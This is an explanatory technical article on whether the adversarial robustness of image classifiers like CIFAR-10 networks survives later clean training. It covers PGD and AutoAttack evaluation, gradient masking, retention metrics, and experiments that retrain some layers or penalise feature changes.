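# Does adversarial robustness last once the training perturbations stop?

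## What adversarial training is and how the perturbations can be removed

Adversarial training is a way to make a neural network resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. During training, an algorithm alters each input to make the network err, and the network learns from the altered input with its correct label. Researchers developed the method mostly on image classifiers, which take in a picture's pixel values and return a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. It works up to a point, but it is slow and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures somewhat. Someone who takes over such a network may well want to train it further on ordinary data, to regain accuracy or adapt it to a new task. The question is how much of the resistance would remain after that training.

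### Adversarial examples and the budget

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, GoogLeNet labeled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person, and 0.007 is about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

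An adversarial perturbation combines thousands of tiny changes that all move the network's output in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a simple linear model, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Most of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, for which n is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. With ε at 8/255, the output rises by about 96 times m. If the signs of the shifts were random and the weights were all the same size, the shifts would mostly cancel, and the output would typically move by less than 2 times m. This is why random noise rarely fools a network that a chosen perturbation of the same size fools easily.

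An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input, chosen to make a model err. The budget ε caps its size, usually by allowing no pixel value to change by more than ε. The standard CIFAR-10 budget is written as 8/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, and as 8 when they run from 0 to 255.

### The objective, and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, the loss L being a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each picture with the worst loss that any perturbation within the budget could cause:

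$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

For a picture x with label y, the inner maximisation finds the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data 𝒟. *Adversarial Training*, a 2024 survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, gives this as the common formula.

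Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a real network, so training relies on an approximation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated steps uphill on the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2.

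If one colour value in a picture is 120, the budget lets it end anywhere from 112 to 128. PGD begins by moving it to a random point in that range, say 125. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the gradient shows that raising the value would raise the loss, PGD moves the value up to 127. Another upward step would make it 129, so the projection returns it to 128. PGD moves all 3,072 values in the picture together in this way, and it computes a new gradient at every step because the picture has changed. The weights change only after the seventh step, when the optimiser computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the perturbed picture and takes one ordinary step to lower the loss. Training then discards the perturbed picture. The next time the original picture is used, PGD starts from a new random point and computes the perturbation using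 the current weights.

Adversarial training with PGD takes two shortcuts, and Mądry and colleagues checked both. The first is to use one run of PGD instead of finding the true maximum of the loss. They restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several test pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, so a single run seems to be a fair substitute. The second is to treat the perturbed picture as fixed while updating the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition strictly holds for these networks, but in practice the adversarial loss fell steadily.

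Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that an iteration of adversarial training with the now common ten-step attack takes nine times as much computing time as a regular training iteration.

In this scheme, only the attack pushes the network toward robustness. Without the attack, the loss does not distinguish a robust network from a fragile one that performs equally well on clean images. Clean training therefore does not directly reward the network for preserving or destroying robustness, so experiments are needed to find out whether robustness lasts.

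Some recipes train on both clean and perturbed pictures from the start. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the two equally in their loss, and Bartoldson and colleagues also used a loss that balances them. Removing the perturbations from such a recipe means dropping the loss term for perturbed pictures and continuing to train on the clean ones.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the trade between them

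Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines ideal robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A better attack might have caused errors on some of those images, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the ideal value.

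Accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound can be loose. With the same weights and perturbation budget, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A reported robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the budget. It can also fail to reflect robustness at all if the model has gradient masking, which means that it looks robust only because its gradients mislead the attack.

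In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) found the usual trade-off when they compared an ordinarily trained network with the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released. They tested both under PGD-20, the twenty-step version of the attack. Both networks are now historical. The current state of the art is listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

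| CIFAR-10 network, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Shafahi and colleagues) | 95.01% | 0.00% | PGD-20 |
| Adversarial training (Shafahi and colleagues) | 87.25% | 45.84% | PGD-20 |
| Best on RobustBench, April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |

In the older pair, adversarial training raised robust accuracy by about 46 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points. Without adversarial training, the network classified 95% of the original pictures correctly but none of them after PGD had altered them, so zero is the baseline for measuring any robustness that remains once the training perturbations stop.

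Bartoldson and colleagues trained the network in the bottom row with 300 million synthetic images. A rival entry reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a further attack reduced that to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second. The older network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on RobustBench, so the field has gained nearly 30 points since. From a small test with human viewers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people give the original label to only about 90% of the attacked pictures, because the perturbation has changed the rest enough that the label no longer fits. A perfect score is therefore not quite the right target for networks.

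Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on clean pictures, though by less than it once did. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The adversarially trained networks were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures, or 7.92 points when only the 41 exact design matches were counted. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the average gap was 17.47 points. With gaps this large, it is tempting to finish with some clean training to recover part of the lost accuracy.

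### Four ways to remove the perturbations

"Removing the perturbations" can mean several different interventions, and a result about one need not carry over to the others.

The simplest way to remove the perturbations is to keep training the whole network on the same pictures with the attack switched off. In the formula above, this sets ε to zero and changes nothing else. The natural measure of the outcome is retention, the share of the robustness gained by adversarial training that remains after the clean training. For the pair in the table, the gain was 45.84 points, so if clean training lowered the robust network's accuracy under attack to 22.92%, retention would be one half. Shafahi and colleagues ran a similar experiment, with perturbed CIFAR-10 as the old task and clean CIFAR-10 as the new one, but they added a penalty to the loss that grew as the network's internal features moved away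 from those of the robust original. Because the penalty itself pushes the network to stay robust, it is hard to tell from that experiment what clean training does on its own.

One can also retrain only part of the network. In another experiment, Shafahi and colleagues divided a robust classifier into 17 blocks, reset the last few to new starting values, and trained only those on clean images while the rest stayed frozen. Such an experiment can show where in the network the robustness is. But because the frozen weights can't change, a high robustness score afterward isn't evidence that the same robustness would survive if every weight were trained.

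In a third case, which is common in practice, someone takes a network trained on a large collection of images and trains all of it further on a smaller collection for a new task. If the original network was robust and the new training is clean, this removes the perturbations but also replaces the images and labels. Low robust accuracy afterwards could therefore come from the clean training, the unfamiliar images or the newly trained output layer. There is also no earlier robust accuracy to compare with, because the network couldn't perform the new task before training on it. Retention in the strict sense is undefined here, so researchers have to use other comparisons, such as with a network adversarially trained on the new task directly.

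Finally, training may continue with a different kind of perturbation, such as random noise. How much this differs from clean training depends on how much robustness the substitute can produce by itself. Goodfellow and colleagues tested noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network trained with a random shift of plus or minus ε on each pixel misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network with no such training and 17.9% for a larger network trained on adversarial examples. Single-step attacks can also fail as substitutes. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets, networks trained only on single-step perturbations learned to handle those but had no robustness to PGD. Each of these networks had the same kind of training throughout, so the results show how much robustness noise or a weak attack can build, but not whether either could help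 maintain robustness a network already had.

All four interventions change the network's weights, but testing a finished network on clean pictures does not. The 87.25% and the 45.84% in the table belong to the same network, and measuring the first figure did not affect the second. "Performance without perturbations" can refer to either a clean test or a clean phase of training, but only the training can reduce or remove a network's robustness.

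### Path dependence

Path dependence means that a trained model's behaviour depends on the course of its training, as well as on its final objective and data. For example, two networks might finish training on the same clean images with the same loss, but one might still be more robust because of perturbations it was trained on earlier.

A switch experiment tests for this. The experimenter turns the perturbations on or off at a chosen point in a run, holds everything else fixed, and compares the result with a run that never had them. Suppose both runs end with the same clean training, but the network that never had adversarial training scores 0.00% under PGD-20 and the other scores 20%. The final objective and data can't explain the difference, because they were the same for both networks, though researchers dispute which differences of this sort deserve the name. Continued clean training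 on the same images is the easiest case to interpret, since only the attack changes at the switch. A new task can also work, provided a robust network and an ordinary one go through the same later training and are compared at the end.

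## How to test whether robustness remains

A switch experiment ends with an attack on the retrained network, and the experimenter has to compute that attack from the network's current weights. Perturbed test pictures from before the switch shouldn't be reused, even though this would avoid most of the test's computation, because their perturbations followed the gradients of the earlier weights, which clean training has since changed.

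The linear model from the previous section shows how much a test with saved images can understate fragility. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget, a perturbation that matched the sign of every weight raised the output by about 96 times the average weight size, m. Suppose all the weights are the same size and further training flips the sign of a quarter of them. The old perturbation now pushes the output the wrong way on a quarter of the inputs, so it raises the output by only 48m. A perturbation computed from the new weights would still raise it by 96m, so the model is as fragile as before.

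In real networks, old perturbations lose some but not all of their strength. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that perturbations made in one epoch (one pass through the training data) still have some strength against the network in later epochs, because the weights change little in between. In *Renofeation* (2020), PGD examples built on a pretrained network often fooled networks fine-tuned from it, but not networks retrained without its weights. A falling success rate for old perturbations may only mean that the weights have changed. A saved picture that still fools the new network is a genuine adversarial example and evidence against the network's robustness, but a fresh attack might succeed even if the saved picture fails.

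### From one gradient step to an ensemble of attacks

The fastest attack takes a single step. It computes the gradient once, at the original image, and moves every pixel value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss. This works well only if the loss keeps rising in roughly that direction. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, and experimenters usually strengthen it with restarts. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, ran PGD-20 from three random starting points per image and kept the worst result for each.

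More steps don't necessarily make PGD much stronger. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that with a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few iterations. The paper's variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped rising. After each halving, it resumes from the point with the highest loss so far.

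The attack also needs a loss to climb. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the training loss, which is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct class y. Carlini and Wagner proposed a margin loss that uses the logits instead. These are the raw class scores z, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities:

$$L_{\mathrm{CW}}(x,y) = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

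The margin loss is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the correct one, so raising it moves the model toward an error. Croce and Hein added a version, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the loss unchanged.

The choice of loss can shift measured accuracy by several points, even on a well-behaved network. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports that one robust CIFAR-10 network had 70.28% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 67.29% under a targeted version with the DLR loss that aims at several wrong classes in turn. The targeted attack took about seven times as long.

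AutoAttack combines four attacks so that the experimenter doesn't have to pick one. Two are forms of APGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the targeted DLR loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping those that help the attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that had no random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one network, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the networks.

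AutoAttack was still the standard in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. But Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, and some defences need an attack designed around them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines such an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences this way and concluded that nobody can automate the process.

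*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how much an adaptive attack can matter. The paper tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that adds random noise to its input and combines predictions from several of its layers by an unusual rule. The classifier kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. The adaptive attack replaced the combining rule with a simple average while computing the perturbations, averaged the gradients over many draws of the noise, and took more steps. It reduced accuracy to about 11%.

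A plain network after clean training has no such mechanisms, so AutoAttack should usually be adequate for it. PGD with cross-entropy may be inadequate even without deliberate defences.

### How extra layers produced false robustness

Shafahi and colleagues found the problem in a network that had never had adversarial training. They froze the weights of an image classifier trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained new layers on top of it to classify clean CIFAR-100 pictures. Nothing in this training encouraged robustness. With no hidden layers added, accuracy under PGD-20 was 0.00%, as expected, but it rose to 0.03% with one hidden layer, 0.09% with two, 0.31% with three and 6.61% with five. When the researchers instead attacked the network with twenty steps on the Carlini–Wagner loss, accuracy fell back to 0.00%.

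They suspected that the softmax had saturated, meaning that the network put nearly all its probability on one class. A single hidden layer was already enough to fit every training picture. After that, training can still lower the cross-entropy by making the logits larger, which pushes the probability of the correct class closer and closer to 1. The attack then has to work with a gradient that Croce and Hein derive. With its terms grouped by wrong class i, it is:

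$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{CE}} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

If p_y is 0.999, no coefficient in this formula is larger than 0.001. PGD can still work with a small gradient because it uses only the sign of each entry. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilities of all the wrong classes round to zero once the correct logit leads the others by around 100. The whole gradient is then zero, so PGD doesn't move the image from its starting point. The gradient of the Carlini–Wagner loss is the gradient of the highest wrong logit minus that of the correct one. It contains no probabilities, so it doesn't shrink as the network grows more confident.

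Croce and Hein showed the same fault in a published CIFAR-10 network. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing the network's logits by a constant made PGD much more effective, even though this cannot change which class the network picks. Without that correction, the network's accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy and 40.22% under AutoAttack.

Switch experiments risk this error because clean training also tends to make a network more confident. The adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network of Shafahi and colleagues scored 22.76% under PGD-20. Compared with that score, a spurious 6.61% could look as if nearly a third of the robustness had survived. Replacing the cross-entropy in the attack with a margin loss fixes the problem and adds almost no computation. When Shafahi and colleagues built the extra layers on a robust ImageNet network instead, its real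 robustness held up under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also uses a margin loss.

Several other checks can expose gradient masking. If a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, the gradients are probably misleading, as *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes. Any sound attack should reduce accuracy to zero when the perturbation is unlimited, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends testing this and treating a failure as a fault in the attack. Passing such checks does not rule out gradient masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample to a widely used checklist of five symptoms.

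An attack can also be too strong because it exceeds the perturbation budget. A bug in the first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget, which made the defence look weaker than it was. For the corrected version, they saved the final perturbed images and checked them with a separate program. It is sensible to do the same before reporting that robustness has disappeared.

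### Calculating retention

Once the attack is sound, the result can go into a single ratio:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{A_{\text{now}} - A_{\text{clean-only}}}{A_{\text{switch}} - A_{\text{clean-only}}}$$

A_switch is robust accuracy when the perturbations stop, and A_now is robust accuracy after some amount of clean training. A_clean-only is the robust accuracy of a comparable network that never had adversarial training. All three must use the same attack, perturbation budget and test images. Retention is 1 if the network has kept all the robustness it gained from adversarial training, and 0 if it is no more robust than the clean-only network. Subtracting A_clean-only matters most at small budgets, where even a network without adversarial training may classify some perturbed images correctly.

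In a CIFAR-10 experiment, for example, Shafahi and colleagues penalised changes to the network's internal features. Robust accuracy was 45.84% at the start, and the clean-only network scored 0.00%. With the lightest penalty, the network finished at 45.31%, a retention of 0.99. With a penalty ten times heavier, it finished at 46.54%, a retention of 1.02.

A value above 1 may partly reflect better classification overall rather than greater robustness, because clean accuracy also rose, from 87.25% to 87.81%, after training on clean pictures. In a similar experiment, Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that part of a rise in accuracy under PGD came from the network having become a better classifier. The gain here is also small compared with the sampling error, which is about half a point for a score near 46% on 10,000 test images.

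A large rise in clean accuracy can hide a loss of robustness. Suppose a network classifies 80% of pictures correctly without an attack and 40% under attack when it switches to clean training. After clean training, the figures are 90% and 42%. If a network trained only on clean pictures scores zero under attack, retention is 42/40, or 1.05, which suggests that no robustness was lost. But the share of correctly classified pictures that withstood the attack fell from 50% to just under 47%.

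Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy doesn't fully solve this problem. The images that the network has only just learned to classify may be the closest to being misclassified, and they would lower the ratio even if the other images were as robust as before. It is more informative to count how many of the images that withstood the attack when the training perturbations stopped still withstand it. Learning to classify new images doesn't by itself change that count.

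The ratio is also unstable when adversarial training improved robustness only slightly. If the gain was only two points, an error of one point in the final measurement changes retention by 50 percentage points. The three accuracies should therefore always appear next to the ratio.

### Several budgets and many checkpoints

Retention at one perturbation budget may not indicate retention at another. For example, a network might withstand most perturbations of 8/255 when it switches to clean training, but only those up to 3/255 afterward. It would then have lost almost all its robustness at 8/255 and kept almost all of it at 2/255. Only a curve of accuracy against budget would show the full change.

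The ranking of networks also depends on the budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compared 20 CIFAR-10 defences under AutoAttack, using a budget that capped the Euclidean length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel value. When they varied the budget beyond the usual one, 17 of the defences moved at least five places in the ranking. They recommend attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation for each image, because those distances give the accuracy at every budget.

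Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, summarise the curve with a measure they call expected robustness. It is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to a chosen maximum ε:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon}\mathrm{Acc}_{e}\;de$$

Here Acc_e is the accuracy under attack at budget e. The researchers measure accuracy at every multiple of 1/255, join the points with straight lines, and calculate the area underneath.

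They used the measure to compare training at a fixed budget with training in which the budget rises gradually. For Swin, an image network, on Caltech256, a collection of everyday objects, the two methods came out almost level at the maximum budget of 8/255:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 68.87% | 38.10% | 53.40% |
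| Rising | 80.27% | 38.67% | 60.26% |

The robust accuracies differ by about half a point, but the expected robustness differs by nearly seven. Much of that difference comes from the low end of the curve, where clean accuracy has a direct effect, so expected robustness is a good summary of overall performance but a slightly awkward measure of retention. For example, a network with 95% clean accuracy that failed on every picture from 1/255 upward would still score about 6% over the range to 8/255. Anyone who uses expected robustness in the retention formula should therefore also calculate it for the clean-only network and show the curves.

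The timing of the tests matters as much as the budget. A single test at the end of clean training cannot show whether robustness fell early and then settled or is still falling. If half of it remains at that point, the result is lasting in the first case, but in the second it depends on when training stopped. Testing many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training, distinguishes the two cases.

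Computing time limits how thoroughly anyone can test whether robustness remains. Ngnawé and colleagues could test a network at perturbation budgets from 0 to 16/255 in five minutes or less with APGD, while AutoAttack needed at least four hours and sometimes more than 24. At those rates, testing twenty checkpoints would take under two hours with APGD and at least 80 with AutoAttack. A reasonable compromise is to run APGD on every checkpoint, with a margin loss as well as cross-entropy, and to run AutoAttack only on the checkpoint where the training perturbations stop, the final checkpoint, and any in between with surprising results.

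APGD takes less compute than AutoAttack, but it is least reliable when little robustness is left. On aircraft photographs at 8/255, one Swin network scored 22.40% under APGD and 21.50% under AutoAttack, which is close enough for most purposes. Another scored 2.70% under APGD but only 0.80% under AutoAttack. An experimenter therefore needs AutoAttack, the stronger attack, to show that a little robustness has survived.

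### Attacks and certificates

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a lower bound requires certified methods, which prove that no perturbation within the budget can change the network's prediction on a given image. The lower bound is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that have such a proof. The two bounds are occasionally close. For one MNIST network trained with certification in mind, Croce and Hein cite a proven lower bound of 93.32%, and AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 points.

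Certified bounds are unlikely to be tight after clean training. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, warns that they often fall far below the true robustness, especially when the network wasn't trained for certification. Certifying almost no images would therefore be weak evidence that the robustness had gone. Randomised smoothing, which also gives guarantees, combines the network's predictions on many noisy copies of each image. Its guarantee is probabilistic and applies to the combined classifier, not to the original network's single prediction.

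Most measurements of retention thus rest on attacks, which give only upper bounds on robust accuracy. If an attack that stays within the perturbation budget leaves a network with 3% accuracy, the true robust accuracy on those images is at most 3%, but if it leaves 30%, a stronger attack might lower that figure. Retention divides the bound after clean training by the bound before it, so it could be too high or too low. The earlier figure, for the adversarially trained network, is usually fairly reliable. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack gave a figure less than two points below the one from PGD-20. The figure after clean training is more doubtful, particularly if it comes from cross-entropy PGD alone.

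## Retraining parts of a robust image classifier on clean images

A robust image classifier can keep most of its robustness when some of its layers are retrained on clean images. How much it keeps depends on which layers are retrained and whether they start from their robust weights or from scratch.

Shafahi and colleagues ran their 17-block experiment to find out where in a network the robustness lies. They used two adversarially trained classifiers, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and their own CIFAR-100 network, trained the same way. Both are Wide ResNets, a common type of image network. The researchers first reset the last block, trained only that block on clean images for 20,000 iterations, and measured accuracy under the PGD-20 attack. They repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on until they had retrained the whole network.

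Retraining only the last blocks did not reduce robustness. Robust accuracy even rose slightly when the researchers retrained just the final classification layer and the normalisation block before it, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. They concluded that a network's robustness comes mainly from its features, the internal values that it computes from an image and passes to the final layer. If a perturbation hardly changes those features, a new final layer receives nearly the same input as it would for the unperturbed image and will usually give the same answer.

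A low robustness score after a block is reset and retrained on clean images shows only that clean training failed to rebuild the robustness. It doesn't show that clean training destroys robust weights, because the reset had already destroyed them.

### Early and late layers

Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, ran a similar experiment with a control. Their CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet with a first convolution, four groups of further convolutions and a final linear layer. After adversarial training, they froze the early layers, reset the later ones and retrained those for 80 epochs. For each dividing point between frozen and reset layers, they retrained once on clean images and once on perturbed ones. The run on perturbed images is the control, showing how much robustness is lost through resetting alone. The adversarially trained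 network originally scored 48.38% under a 100-step PGD attack, and retention below is the share of that score that remained after clean retraining. No baseline is subtracted because a network that never had adversarial training scored 0.00% under the same attack.

| Layers reset and retrained | Clean accuracy after clean retraining | Robust accuracy after clean retraining | Robust accuracy after adversarial retraining | Retention |
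|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.01% | 48.38% | 48.38% | 1.00 |
| Final linear layer | 84.90% | 45.05% | 48.06% | 0.93 |
| Fourth group onward | 86.18% | 29.34% | 45.13% | 0.61 |
| Third group onward | 89.51% | 12.47% | 47.25% | 0.26 |
| Second group onward | 92.03% | 1.43% | 47.53% | 0.03 |

Adversarial retraining restored nearly all the robustness at every dividing point, so most of the loss under clean retraining comes from the missing perturbations. The decline is steadier than the one Shafahi and colleagues saw, and it begins with the final layer. One possible reason is batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using averages that the network collects during training. Bakiskan and colleagues let those averages keep updating in the frozen layers, so clean retraining also slightly changed the early part of the network. Another is their learning rate, which started at 0.1, a hundred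 times higher than in the block experiment.

Bakiskan and colleagues argue that early layers contribute more to robustness than late ones. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) had already reached the stronger conclusion that a network is robust if and only if its early layers learned from perturbed images. They divided VGG and ResNet networks into six modules each, then reset and retrained some of the modules. On CIFAR-10, retraining just the first two on clean images removed the robustness and hardly affected clean accuracy.

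The detailed results of Bakiskan and colleagues don't support so strong a claim. The first convolution and first group of their network roughly match the first two modules of Siddiqui and Breuel. Retraining these early layers on clean images left 0.21% robust accuracy, in line with the earlier finding. But retraining all the later layers on clean images left only 1.43%, even though the early layers had learned from perturbed images, so robust early layers were not enough to keep the network robust.

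Adversarially trained early layers weren't strictly necessary either. In another run, Bakiskan and colleagues trained the whole network on clean images, froze the early part and adversarially retrained the rest. Robust accuracy reached 43.10%, only about five points below that of the fully adversarially trained network, so the later layers had evidently learned to compensate for early ones that weren't robust. But with the first two groups of layers frozen after clean training, robust accuracy reached only 17.45%, and with still more layers frozen, the network couldn't learn at all.

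The better evidence that early layers matter for robustness comes from retraining one layer at a time. When Bakiskan and colleagues reset only the first convolution and retrained it on clean images, robust accuracy fell from 48.38% to 14.09%. Doing the same to the final layer lowered it only to 45.05%. They also measured how much a perturbation changed each layer's output, relative to the size of that output on the clean image. In an ordinary network, this ratio grew quickly through the early layers and kept growing in later ones, while adversarial training kept it much smaller. An early layer that amplifies the perturbation passes a larger change to every later layer, which could explain why retraining the first layer on clean images lowers robust accuracy so much.

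Bakiskan and colleagues relied partly on cross-entropy, because accuracy under attack was near zero whenever only the first few layers were robust. Cross-entropy under attack was 19.77 when the first convolution and first group were robust and the rest were clean-trained, compared with 38.05 for a fully clean-trained network. They took this to show that the early layers contribute to robustness, but the evidence is weak because cross-entropy also falls when a network makes the same mistakes with smaller logits. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences between neighbouring layers may be noise.

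The pattern also changes with the dataset. On ImageNet, Siddiqui and Breuel found that the middle modules of a ResNet-50 mattered as well. They trained that network with a faster single-step attack and perturbations of up to 4/255, so ImageNet's larger images may not be the only reason for the difference.

These experiments suggest that robustness depends on how the layers work in combination, and that individual early layers are especially sensitive to retraining. They don't establish what happens when the whole network continues training on clean images from its robust weights.

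### Training every layer with a feature penalty

Freezing the features preserves their robustness but limits what the network can learn. Shafahi and colleagues moved their robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 by training only a new final layer on clean pictures. It reached 72.05% clean accuracy, compared with 83.05% when the features came from an ordinary network. To improve on this, they trained every layer but penalised changes to the features:

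$$\min_{\theta,w}\; L(z(x,\theta),y,w) + \lambda\,\lVert z(x,\theta)-z_0(x)\rVert_2$$

Here z(x, θ) denotes the network's current features for image x, taken just before the final layer, and z₀(x) denotes the original robust network's features for the same image. The final layer's weights are w, and θ is all the other weights. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images, and the second is the penalty. A large λ keeps the features nearly unchanged, and setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning.

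The penalty adapts a method from lifelong learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without losing old abilities. It needs no attack during training. To limit computation, Shafahi and colleagues calculated the robust features once for each training picture and stored them.

Retention is strictly undefined for a new task, but the network with frozen features provides a substitute. Its 17.70% accuracy under PGD-20 shows how much robustness the original features provide on the new task when clean training cannot change them. With ordinary features, accuracy under PGD-20 was 0.00%.

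| λ, CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Share of the frozen-feature figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% | 0.27 |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% | 0.87 |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% | 1.05 |
| Features frozen | 72.05% | 17.70% | 1.00 |

With almost no penalty, the network learned the new task well but lost nearly all its robustness. A penalty of 0.005 kept the robustness and still raised clean accuracy by about seven points over frozen features. However, even the frozen features reached only 17.70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 39% of the 45.84% that Mądry and colleagues' network reached after direct adversarial training.

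Robustness also fell when the old and new images came from the same collection, so a change of collection does not fully explain the loss. Shafahi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes, adversarially trained a network on one set and moved it to the other. With λ at 0.001, robust accuracy was only 1.92%, about 12% of the 15.86% that frozen features gave.

### Continuing on the same images

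When the robust CIFAR-10 network was retrained on clean versions of the same images, its retention was 0.99 with a penalty of only λ = 0.00001. In the move from CIFAR-100, the network kept only 27% of the frozen-feature figure, even with a penalty a hundred times heavier. This suggests that most of the robustness on clean CIFAR-10 would have survived without the penalty.

But the penalty's effect depends on the classification loss as well as on λ. The classification loss changes the features less when the network already performs the task well, so a light penalty might be enough to preserve them when retraining on the same images but not on new ones. A run on the same images without the penalty would show whether this is the case, but Shafahi and colleagues don't report one.

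Their CIFAR-100 results give some reason for caution. With the lightest penalty, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 22.76% to 21.83%, a retention of 0.96, while heavier penalties kept it above its original value. The lightest penalty also gave the lowest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Removing the penalty entirely might have lowered robust accuracy somewhat more.

The gains with heavier penalties may not be real improvements in robustness. With λ at 0.001, the CIFAR-100 network scored 24.31% under PGD-20, a retention of 1.07, but its 23.17% under the Carlini–Wagner loss was almost the same as the 23.16% it scored before clean training. Cross-entropy PGD was the stronger of the two attacks before clean training but the weaker one afterwards, as one would expect if the training had made the network more confident.

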